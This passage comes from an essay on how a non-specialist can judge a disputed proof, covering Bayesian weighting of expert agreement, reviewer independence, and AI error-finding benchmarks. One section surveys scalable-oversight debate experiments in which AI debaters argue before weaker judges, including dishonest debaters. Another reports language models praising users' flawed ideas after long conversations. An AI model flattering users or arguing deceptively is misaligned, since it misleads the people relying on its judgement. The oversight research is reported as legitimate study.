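One popular approach to P versus NP runs into this barrier. The author lists all the fast programs and defines a problem whose answer on the first input is the opposite of the first program's, on the second input the opposite of the second program's, and so on, so no program on the list can solve it. This trick, called diagonalisation, is more than a century old and is sound. But the author must also show that the problem is in NP, which is difficult because some programs on the list take n² steps, others take n¹⁰⁰, and the exponent has no upper limit. The trick also works with any black box, so the proof must use something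 more. A reader should go straight to the page that claims to put the problem in NP.

Finding this hard step is often the best way to understand a proof, as Tao discusses in another essay. The referee who opened a 70-page paper at page 37 was looking for it. Aaronson compares a paper without a hard step to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing. You may not be able to prove him wrong, but you have good reason to doubt him because you never crossed an ocean.

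The hard step in the safety preprint is probably how the agent learns what is dangerous. If an agent must press one of two unmarked buttons, knows nothing about them, and one causes an explosion, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong one. A theorem that guarantees no unsafe actions must therefore assume that the agent starts with some information about the danger or can gain it safely. If the theorem allows some mistakes, the agent can learn from them, but the computer scientist would still want to know how many it must make to learn.

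It is harder to judge whether a proof's methods are too weak for the problem. Aaronson called this the "slipperiest" of his signs, though often the decisive one. In August 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena released "PRIMES is in P", a correct proof that an algorithm can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime. A commenter on Aaronson's list thought the paper should fail three of his tests, because it had no new idea, did not build on earlier work and used methods that were too weak.

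Aaronson disagreed. When he first read the paper, he saw a big new idea, a reason why nobody had thought of it earlier and a serious use of number theory. Fast tests that used random choices already existed, so a fast test without them did not seem impossibly far off. The proof starts from a simple fact. A whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when all the middle coefficients of (x + 1)ⁿ are multiples of n. In (x + 1)³ = x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1, both middle coefficients are multiples of 3. In (x + 1)⁴ the middle coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. A number with hundreds of digits has far too many coefficients to check, and the hard step is to prove that a much smaller calculation is enough. Someone who saw only the familiar algebra could have dismissed a correct paper. If the hard step seems to be missing, the computer scientist should ask a specialist about it before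 drawing a conclusion. She can rely on a counterexample she has checked herself.

### What the conclusion still claims

Some papers drop their main claim before the end. In Aaronson's example, the abstract says "we show the problem is in P" but the conclusion says the method "seems to work". The computer scientist can check for this without special knowledge by copying out the main claim from the title, abstract, theorem and conclusion, and comparing the versions. She should also list every condition in the theorem. The abstract might refer to "learning agents" when the theorem covers only agents in surroundings that never change. That would exclude a chemical plant, because its equipment wears out.

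A reader should also compare versions of the preprint, because a saved copy may contain a claim that the author has since dropped. Friedland's first version announced a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. Two days later he changed the title to "On the graph isomorphism problem" and wrote that his key equation "is probably wrong". By 9 January, the only claim left in the abstract was that the paper related the problem to certain systems of equations.

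### Signs of presentation

Four of Aaronson's ten signs mainly concern how a paper looks, and the other six concern what it argues.

| Signs of presentation | Signs of content |
|---|---|
| The authors do not use TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics | The authors misunderstand the question |
| The paper does not build on earlier work, or even mention it | The argument would prove something much stronger, perhaps something false |
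| It spends a lot of space on standard material | It conflicts with a known impossibility result |
| It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | The claim becomes weaker by the end |
| | There is no new idea |
| | The methods seem too weak for the problem |

Aaronson never treated the ten signs as proof that a paper was right or wrong, even if it passed them all or failed several. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) added five more signs, such as a failure to thank any expert for comments. It also suggested giving a major result from an unlikely source at most a 5 per cent chance of holding up, before looking at the paper. That figure was a guess about famous problems, and a more routine theorem deserves a higher starting probability.

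Presentation used to help readers spot wrong papers because authors who hadn't learned a field's conventions often hadn't learned the field either. Aaronson estimated that checking whether a paper was typeset in TeX caught at least 60 per cent of wrong claims of a breakthrough. If 40 per cent of wrong papers and 98 per cent of correct ones used TeX, using it had a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.4, or about 2.5, in favour of a paper being correct. An AI model can now typeset a paper in TeX for anyone who asks. If 95 per cent of wrong papers use it, the ratio is only 1.03.

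Models can also imitate some signs of content. Fortnow usually received about one P versus NP paper a month, but in April 2025 he reported receiving seven in two weeks. One author replied to his post, describing 12 papers, more than 100,000 words, a "complete barrier analysis" and a machine-checked proof, and said ChatGPT had reviewed the work and found no logical errors. Another commenter opened the files and found that the theorem named "P_not_equal_NP" stated only "True". A second author then complained that the work repeated the wording of their own arXiv submission, and someone replied that both seemed to have used ChatGPT.

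Fortnow recommends that authors ask an AI model for a critical review before they send him anything, but the answer may depend on how they ask. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax warns that a model may praise an idea after a long conversation with its author. Eggsyntax advises authors to use a different model with no memory of the conversation, not to say that the work is their own, and to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. Eggsyntax also tells them to test their hypothesis with an experiment, but admits that this does not quite apply to pure mathematics. For a theorem, trying a simple case can partly serve as that test.

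The post also says that the use of an AI model is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea. A reader still has to look at the content, and sometimes a very basic check is enough. In a comment on the post, eggsyntax described forum posts that added quantities in different units, such as the number of seconds since the Big Bang and a level of "meaningness".

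## Whose word should count, and how can a non-specialist tell?

Suppose the computer scientist sends page 31 of the preprint to two specialists in learning theory. One says the central lemma is fine, but the other says it is wrong because the proof treats two random quantities as independent when they are not. She can't settle the matter by rereading the page, so she has to decide which specialist to believe.

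In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another. He argued that when two experts contradict each other, it doesn't help to follow the rule, accepted by some philosophers, that we may believe whatever anyone tells us unless we have a reason not to. Nobody can be entitled to believe both experts. Goldman also disagreed with Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust in experts as blind, because a novice who can't follow either expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that one of them knows more. He suggested five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts exchange, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

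### Watching two experts argue

Goldman called a statement "esoteric" if a novice cannot judge whether it is true, and "exoteric" if he can. Most premises of a technical argument are esoteric, so a novice who hears the argument can seldom accept its conclusion on its merits. But he can watch how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any, the first probably knows more. Goldman did not mean that a novice should believe whoever debates better. A quick, smooth reply may come from someone who has thought about the objection before, or from a witness whose lawyer has coached her.

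Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that a novice can tell a genuine expert from a skilled debater. The novice can judge only whether a rebuttal sounds convincing, and a well-prepared debater will sound more convincing than an expert who lacks debating skill.

The computer scientist is better off, because whether a statement is esoteric depends on the listener. She has studied probability, so she can ask the first specialist why the two quantities are independent and see whether his answer is about those quantities. If the second specialist produces an example with two actions in which the quantities rise and fall together, she can check it herself and no longer has to compare the two specialists.

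AI safety researchers have tested whether listening to two sides helps, because they hope that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having the systems argue. Typically, a judge must answer a question about a story she has not read, while two debaters who have read it argue for different answers. Parrish and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found that people did no better with the arguments than without them.

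Longer exchanges gave better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after questioning a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent with no help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Judges were about 10 per cent more accurate with two opposed AI advisers than with one.

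These gains may not carry over to proofs. A debater who has read the story can quote the sentence that settles the question, and the judge will recognise it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges that were weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the judges when they lacked the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where judges lack skill rather than access to a text.

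An honest debater may also be unable to point to the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this problem in *Debate update*, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that the honest one knew was wrong, even though he couldn't tell which step was at fault. Carlos Simpson was in much the same position when he argued against Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem. The computer scientist should therefore give the second specialist a good deal of credit if he names a particular step, but if he can't, she shouldn't take that as a sign that the lemma is right.

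### When agreement counts

Suppose a third specialist says that she also thinks the lemma is fine. Goldman showed with Bayes' rule that her agreement may be worth a lot or nothing. The likelihood ratio for two endorsements is the ratio for the first multiplied by this fraction:

(chance that the second expert agrees with the first, if the claim is true) / (chance that she agrees with him, if the claim is false)

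Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1/1 and her agreement adds nothing. A less devoted follower who agrees with him 80 per cent of the time, whether he is right or wrong, also adds nothing, because the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. A thousand such followers would add nothing either. This holds even if the guru is very reliable, in which case his followers are very reliable too.

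The computer scientist's credence in the proof rose from 0.6 to 0.75 after her colleague spent an afternoon on the central lemma and found no fault. If a second reader of the same ability checks the lemma without knowing his verdict and also finds no fault, her credence rises to 0.86, provided the two readers' chances of missing an error are independent. If the second reader hears the verdict and agrees without checking, her credence stays at 0.75. If the second reader hears the verdict but still checks some steps before agreeing, her credence ends up between 0.75 and 0.86. For example, it rises to 0.79 if that reader would agree 95 per cent of the time when the proof is sound and 75 per cent of the time when it is broken.

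An expert's opinion can count even if she has consulted another expert. Goldman also allowed for someone who listens to the first expert's reasons, looks for objections he never considered, and agrees only after answering them. For the lemma, this could be a reader who tries to find errors in the colleague's notes.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may treat them as independent and count how many hold each view. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same person. Mathematicians also hear of new results from the same few talks and blogs, so ten of them might call the preprint promising because one respected person did.

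For Levy, the difficulty is that it takes expertise to judge how independent experts are of one another. Scientists have to rely on each other's work. A biologist works within the theory of evolution without having tested it, and how much she should take on trust differs from one field to the next. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty by admitting that most experts disagree with them but attributing the consensus to groupthink, a charge that a novice can't easily refute.

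Asking about one lemma is much easier than asking about a whole discipline. The computer scientist can ask each specialist which pages he read, what he worked out himself and whose opinion he had heard first. A lay reader could ask the same questions, but he might not be able to tell a real answer from a bluff. If a specialist says he derived the main inequality by another method and got a slightly worse constant, the computer scientist can ask to see the derivation and follow at least part of it.

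### Credentials and interests

Goldman treated degrees and professional posts as a form of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so credentials will not reveal a mistake that the whole field shares. Levy adds that in a long-running dispute both sides usually have excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with those casting doubt on climate science. A novice could ask other experts to rate the two sides, but would then have to decide which of those experts to trust.

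A credential shows that someone might be able to check a proof, not that they have checked it. If they work in another area, it may not show even that. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who rely on their own judgement to settle questions outside their field. A layperson sees only that both specialists are professors, but the computer scientist can check their papers to see whether either has ever proved anything with the technique used on page 31.

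To show how interests can matter, Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. He was more concerned about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, so an outsider who asks a second member of the field may hear the same exaggeration.

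Levy draws on a 2017 essay by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, *Living with ignorance in a world of experts*, to argue that experts on every side have aims of their own. Many scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and most care about prestige. A novice can see that both sides have something to gain, but can't measure which side's judgement has suffered more.

With a proof, a reader can often avoid measuring this. If the second specialist is writing a rival paper, his bare opinion that the lemma is wrong should count for less, but his two-action counterexample should count just as much, because the reader can check it without trusting him. If a collaborator of the author would approve 95 per cent of sound proofs and 85 per cent of broken ones, his approval should raise a credence of 0.6 that the proof is sound only to 0.63. Approval from a rival who had hoped to find a mistake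 would be much stronger evidence.

### Track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 an ordinary person could not judge a prediction that Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know things that others don't. Once a novice has confirmed that a few people are experts, he can reasonably extend some trust to the people they train and recommend.

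Levy replies that good records are easiest to find where people need them least. A driver can tell that his new brake pads work, but this does not show that the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. In lasting disputes, the two sides also disagree about what counts as a success. If the records were clear, he argues, people would usually have used them to settle the dispute already.

A mathematician's track record can take decades to become clear. Voevodsky, who coauthored the theorem Simpson disputed, did not accept Simpson's objection until 2013, so anyone who had asked him about it in 2005 would have counted it as Simpson's mistake. A clean record may just mean that nobody has checked the work. And a mathematician who tackles only the hardest problems may have more failures than a less able one who chooses easy ones.

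Huang argues in *Track Records* that even perfect records could mislead. The paper describes a computer simulation of a scientific community in which each scientist tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In every round, she tosses the coin once, updates her beliefs with some random error (larger for some scientists than for others), and predicts the next toss. If she gives heads a 30 per cent chance, she scores 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51 if it lands heads and 1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 0.91 if it lands tails. Her average score is her track record, which everybody can see.

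Huang compared two versions of this community. In one, the scientists ranked each other by track record but formed their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other, they also considered the beliefs of those with the best records, which made them less accurate overall. The most respected scientists also became less likely to be the most accurate. Huang attributes this to the community settling too early on the opinions of a few people. Unlike the scientists in this community, real scientists exchange evidence as well as conclusions, so the result is a reason to be cautious about deference but not an estimate of how much harm it does.

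The computer scientist can also build a small track record for each specialist herself. Goldman describes how scientists judge their colleagues by comparing the colleagues' opinions with their own, and then rely on those who pass to judge others. His novice can't do this because he has no opinions in the field that he trusts, but the computer scientist has a few. She has worked out the theorem's two-action case, so she can ask both specialists what the bound should be there. If one answers confidently and wrongly, she should trust him less about page 31.

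### Deferring and thinking for oneself

Levy's main objection is that all five sources of evidence only extend trust that people already have, though he agrees that people use them and that they can lead to knowledge. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the experts they employ, while someone who trusts other institutions follows the same procedure and ends up with different experts. Neither has been more careless, and telling the second person to check credentials more thoroughly would not help. Levy compares novices who try to settle disputes between experts to trespassers. He advises people to "trust well", but concedes that this may not be very useful, and he would rather see institutions make reliable sources easier to recognise.

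This argument is more persuasive about public controversies in which one side has money to spend on looking trustworthy than about an obscure lemma, which hardly anybody has a reason to lie about. The computer scientist also doesn't rely entirely on trust, because she has verified a few facts about the theorem herself. But the warning about trespassing applies more to her than to a layperson, because her partial knowledge makes her more likely to think she has found a mistake in a proof about learning agents and wrongly overrule a specialist.

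Levy objects to outsiders who conclude from their own assessment that experts are wrong, but not to outsiders who question experts. So the non-specialist can keep questioning the first specialist about independence for as long as he will answer. If his answers don't satisfy her, she has a reason to consult another specialist, but not yet a reason to announce that the lemma is false.

If she always defers, she also harms others. In Huang's model, the group did worse when its members adopted the opinions of those who seemed best. Goldman's fraction suggests one reason, which is that a person who repeats an expert's opinion adds no evidence. The computer scientist can limit this harm by writing down her own findings before she hears from the specialists. She can then defer to them when she designs the plant, but tell colleagues separately what she checked and what she took on trust.

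### The abc conjecture

Expert mathematicians have disagreed for more than a decade over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. For 7 + 8 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, much larger than 15. For 5 + 27 = 32, they are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, less than 32. The conjecture states that c is rarely much larger than the product. More exactly, for any fixed power greater than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

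In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture with a theory he had built himself. He had an outstanding record and had proved a well-known conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in 1996, so the 5 per cent ceiling for unlikely sources did not apply. But nobody else had worked through the papers. An outsider could reasonably have given the proof about a 40 per cent chance of being correct. The conjecture he claimed to prove deserved a much higher probability, since many number theorists already believed it for other reasons.

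Over the next five years a few mathematicians declared the proof correct. Several had worked closely with Mochizuki, so their agreement counted for less than agreement among independent readers would have. In December 2017 Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, wrote in a comment on Frank Calegari's blog that he could not follow the proof of a step called Corollary 3.12. Brian Conrad reported there that other readers had told him of trouble with the same step. If Scholze and these readers had not influenced one another, their shared difficulty with one step was better evidence of a problem than the same number of general doubts.

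Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in Mochizuki's area, spent a week with him in Kyoto in March 2018. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, Scholze and Stix then reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 that they thought no small modification could repair. Mochizuki rejected their reading, arguing that they had simplified the theory by treating as identical some objects that it must keep apart.

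An outsider could not decide whether that simplification was legitimate. Both sides had credentials and had answered each other. But she could see that two well-qualified people had named a specific step after a week with the author, and that his reply had not persuaded other specialists. Suppose she thought this outcome had a 10 per cent chance if the proof was sound and a 60 per cent chance if it was broken. Her credence in the proof would have dropped from 0.4 to 0.1. Her credence in the conjecture need hardly have changed, because a gap in the proof would not show that the conjecture was false.

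The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki and whose publisher was his own institute. Fukui notes that a special committee, which excluded Mochizuki, accepted them. That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though the committee's leaders still worked with him. With the ratio of 1.8 estimated earlier for a referee's acceptance, publication would have raised her credence from 0.1 to 0.17. She should probably have raised it less, because the referees knew about the gap that Scholze and Stix had reported, and publication did not persuade the critics that anyone had closed it. With a ratio of 1.2, her credence would have been 0.12. In November 2026, Fukui still described the proof as refereed and published but not accepted by mathematicians.

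Then in early December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a separate proof. According to Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026), he and a colleague had worked on it "heavily heavily" with the AI model Claude, and also announced solutions to a long list of other famous problems in number theory. Alpöge already had a success that any outsider could appreciate. On 20 November he had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Fukui recounts that other people rebuilt it on their own computers and confirmed it within about a day.

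No one could yet do the same with the abc announcement. Hunt (2026) reported in *Levent Alpöge* that it came with 41 Lean files that state the theorems but have placeholders instead of complete proofs. An outsider had good reason to expect this proof to hold up, and much better reason than with Mochizuki's in 2012, because the author's last surprising claim had just passed a public test. But she was still relying on his record. If the proof is correct, it establishes the conjecture but doesn't show that Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 was right.

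### Praise and checking

Experts often praise results they have not checked. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT released a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to the preprint, among 1,018 scientists at a materials company, those who received an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. The eminent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, and David Autor praised it in the press.

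*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists, Acemoglu and Autor, how the tool worked and how an unfamiliar laboratory had gained so much from it. The economists took the questions to MIT, which began a review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

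Acemoglu and Autor were well qualified to judge whether the findings would matter if true. But their praise was very weak evidence that the data were genuine, and two endorsements were hardly better than one, because both depended on what the student had supplied. It took somebody from a neighbouring field to ask the basic questions. A specialist can likewise admire a theorem on the assumption that its proof is right, even though a proof doesn't rely on laboratory data that readers can't see.

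Five physicists gave a more useful kind of testimony in November 2026. OpenAI's models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a quantum theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists as a mathematical object, which is the first part of a million-dollar problem. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that at first only these five, who included a Nobel laureate and an author of the official problem statement, could read the proof.

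A computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, so the committee examined whether it proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced. In an initial statement, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. Three weeks later, on 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

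The committee also reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction is based. The same day, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed and noting the problems it already knew about. An outsider can therefore become more confident in the first result without becoming more confident in the others. The committee's criticisms also make its approval more credible, because someone who had only skimmed the proof would be unlikely to notice that the theorem was slightly too weak. The five signatures still amount to fewer than five independent checks, since the members worked together and issued a joint statement.

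The computer scientist can ask her own two specialists for the same kind of account. If the first says he read the statement of the lemma and assumed the proof was routine, his "fine" is almost no evidence that the proof is correct, however distinguished he is. If he has written out why the two quantities are independent, she can send his explanation to the second specialist and ask which line is wrong.

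## What does it mean that nobody has found an error?

Suppose the second specialist reads the first one's explanation and withdraws his objection to page 31. By now the preprint has been on arXiv for six months, and nobody else has reported a mistake. How much this should reassure the computer scientist depends on how many competent people have looked, how hard they looked, and whether they looked separately. De Toffoli similarly says that apparent proofs are more likely to be genuine if they are simple and have had more and better scrutiny.

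### The value of a clean reading

Suppose a proof contains a fatal error, and each person who reads it has a probability d of finding the error. One reader misses it with probability 1 − d. If n people read the proof independently, they all miss it with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

Let p be the probability of a fatal error before anyone reads the proof. If readers never report errors that aren't there, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after n clean readings:

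p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

For a long, unrefereed proof, 0.5 is a cautious starting value for p. Bernstein, who keeps a list of errors in published proofs, quotes a count by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. It covers 51 papers that the mathematician George Bergman reviewed for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman found an error, though not necessarily a fatal one, in exactly a third of them.

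If d, the probability that one reading finds a fatal error when there is one, is 0.3, then one reading that finds no error lowers the probability of a fatal error from 0.5 to 0.41. Five independent readings that find no error lower it from 0.5 to 0.14, because the probability that all five would miss a fatal error is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and 0.168/1.168 is about 0.14.

If four of the five readers only skimmed the proof because the first had told them it was fine, the computer scientist has only one careful reading, and the probability is still 0.41. The same is true if five people split the 60 pages and read 12 each, since each page then has only one reader.

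Readers who have never spoken to each other can still miss the same errors. Suppose a paper has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, and half of all fatal errors are hard to find. Each reader has a 60 per cent chance of finding an easy error and no chance of finding a hard one, so the average reader catches 30 per cent. After five readers find nothing, the probability of a fatal error is still 0.34, and more such readings can't bring it below a third. Voevodsky's faulty lemma survived about seven years of seminars. The computer scientist may therefore learn more from someone who simulates a small agent than from a sixth person who reads the same pages.

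### Wiles, Blum and a paper nobody reads

Nick Katz, the referee who exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's proof, had missed it when Wiles lectured on the argument a few months earlier. Refereeing gave him a much better chance of finding it. The lectures were a Princeton course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves", and Wiles did not tell the students what it was for. Within weeks they had stopped coming, and Katz was the only listener. In a documentary broadcast by PBS, Katz recalled that as a referee he spent July and August 1993 going through the manuscript line by line and emailing Wiles a question once or twice a day.

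According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the journal divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees, and only Katz and a colleague, Luc Illusie, scrutinised the section with the gap. They worked together, so their review was closer to one independent check than two.

Wiles had announced the proof in June, and the gap came to light in late August. For about the next three months, few people besides the referees and Wiles's confidants knew about it. Other mathematicians were asking for a draft, but he would not release one. Their silence that autumn was no evidence for or against the proof, because they had not been able to read it.

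People found Norbert Blum's error much faster. On 11 August 2017 Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, posted *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem*, in which he claimed to prove that P ≠ NP. He worked with circuits, which compute a yes-or-no answer by combining yes-or-no inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates. In the 1980s researchers had proved that some problems need enormous circuits without NOT gates. Blum claimed that their method of proof also worked when NOT gates were allowed.

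But Éva Tardos had already constructed a function that needs enormous circuits without NOT gates and only fairly small ones with them. Blum's argument would also have applied to her function and shown that those smaller circuits could not exist, so the argument had to be wrong. Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, reported that experts had agreed within about a week that the proof could not be fixed. An anonymous commenter traced the error to the proof of Theorem 6. Blum withdrew the paper on 30 August and explained the mistake in an October note, *The mistake in "A Solution of the P versus NP Problem"* (2017).

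Blum was a respected researcher who had written a clear paper on a famous problem, and experts already had a test for it. With that much attention, the chance d that someone would find any error was high, so a month without an objection would have been good evidence for the proof. It would not have been conclusive, since nobody found the error in Babai's graph isomorphism analysis for about a year.

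If nobody reads a preprint, n is 0 and (1 − d)⁰ is 1, so the probability of a fatal error stays at 0.5 whether the paper has been public for a week or ten years. The computer scientist should therefore look for signs that someone has worked through the proof, such as a revision note on arXiv. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) quotes a note in which an author reports correcting Lemma 4.1 after N. Tedesco pointed out a mistake in the calculations, so someone had evidently checked at least that lemma. The author adds that the main results are unchanged.

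A paper that reuses the proof's method is better evidence than one that only cites the theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) looked for such evidence for ten results that OpenAI had announced together, in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. Other researchers had independently reused one proof's method. For another result, later work confirmed that a well-known conjecture was false, but nobody had reproduced OpenAI's stronger result. A specialist who reviewed a third asked for major revision of some compressed passages. If a preprint contains several theorems, the computer scientist should ask about each one separately.

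### Bets and bounties

Aaronson had not found an error in Deolalikar's proof when he offered $200,000 against it. In 2017 he said he would have bet the same sum against Blum's proof, but the first offer hadn't stopped people from asking him about such papers. He hadn't worked through the details of Blum's paper. He relied instead on his knowledge of the 1980s methods, and thought it safe to bet at 10,000 to 1 that no minor change to them would prove P ≠ NP. At those odds, offering $200,000 would cost him about $20 on average.

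An expert's bet is more credible than a remark because the expert loses money if he is wrong. But it is still one person's opinion, and it adds no scrutiny unless it prompts someone to check the proof.

The ERROR project, which researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, pays reviewers to look for errors in influential published papers. It copies the bounties that software companies offer for security flaws. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for examining a paper and up to 2,500 more for finding errors, depending on how serious they are. The paper's authors must agree to take part, and they also receive a small payment, which is larger if the reviewer finds nothing serious.

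A fee pays for a reading even if the paper is sound, and a bonus for finding a serious error gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. A clean report is therefore some evidence that the paper is sound, because the reviewer would have earned more by finding such an error. If an author offers only a reward for errors, nobody may look, and silence would mean very little. The computer scientist's employer could pay her colleague for two more days on the central lemma and promise a bonus for any fatal error that a specialist confirms. Without that confirmation, the employer might pay the bonus for a misprint.

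### Repeating and predicting experiments

Other researchers can test an empirical claim by repeating the experiment. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted preprints claiming that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor (it carried electric current without resistance) at room temperature and normal pressure. The ingredients were cheap and the recipe was short, so laboratories around the world began making LK-99 within days. A video of a partly levitating flake raised hopes, and the price of bets on the claim jumped.

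By mid-August, *Nature* had reported that LK-99 was not a superconductor. The samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104 °C, close to the temperature at which the Korean team had seen its sudden drop. A laboratory in Stuttgart made pure crystals of LK-99 and found they were insulators. Replications, like readings of a paper, differ in how likely they are to detect an error. The first failed attempts had been weaker evidence, because a laboratory that saw no superconductivity might have made the material badly.

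Researchers have also tested whether people can predict which findings will replicate. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if a finding replicates, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 per cent. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled researchers' forecasts about 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73 per cent of the time. A simple survey did almost as well when judged by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which was 0.56 for the survey and 0.58 for the markets.

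Lay forecasters did somewhat worse. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020), 233 people without professional training in the social sciences read short descriptions of 27 studies and predicted whether each would replicate. They were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

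We can infer little about proofs from these results. A layperson may sense that a psychological effect sounds too good to be true, but that instinct won't help them find a wrong inequality on page 31 of a proof. A market also needs traders and an event that settles their bets, and an obscure theorem about learning agents has neither.

### AI models as error-finders

An AI model can read a preprint that no human has time to read. The best system tested in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) cost about 30 cents a paper to run. Researchers measure how many errors such systems catch by testing them on papers with known errors.

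Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers on AI. They also checked 316 errors that their GPT-5-based system had reported in other published papers. Barkallah and colleagues used real errors. They collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later corrected a particular result, and 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed for First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems.

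| Study | Known errors | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in AI papers | 60%, or 67% of those in mathematics and formulas | 17% of 316 reports |
| Litvak | 100 planted in psychology papers | 30% to 71% by system, 93% for all systems together | Not measured |
| Barkallah and colleagues, arXiv papers | 109 corrected by authors | About 60% after eight runs | Several unconfirmed reports per paper, some perhaps genuine |
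| Barkallah and colleagues, First Proof | 24 identified by referees | 54% with a direct request, 66% with their own method | About 24% of reports |

The figure was lower in the *FLAWS* (2025) benchmark, where GPT-5 identified 39.1 per cent of 713 inserted errors, even though it could name ten suspect passages in each paper. Newer models may well do better, but at detection rates like these, one AI reading that finds no error provides roughly as much evidence as one or two of the human readings in the example above.

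In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that all measures had been reported, and no system flagged the omission. A proof can have the same kind of fault if it depends on the agent's rewards being bounded but doesn't state that assumption.

AI models also find errors that human authors and reviewers have missed. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, a set of 350 problems, to test AI. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a later human review found errors in 42 per cent.

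### Twelve clean reviews

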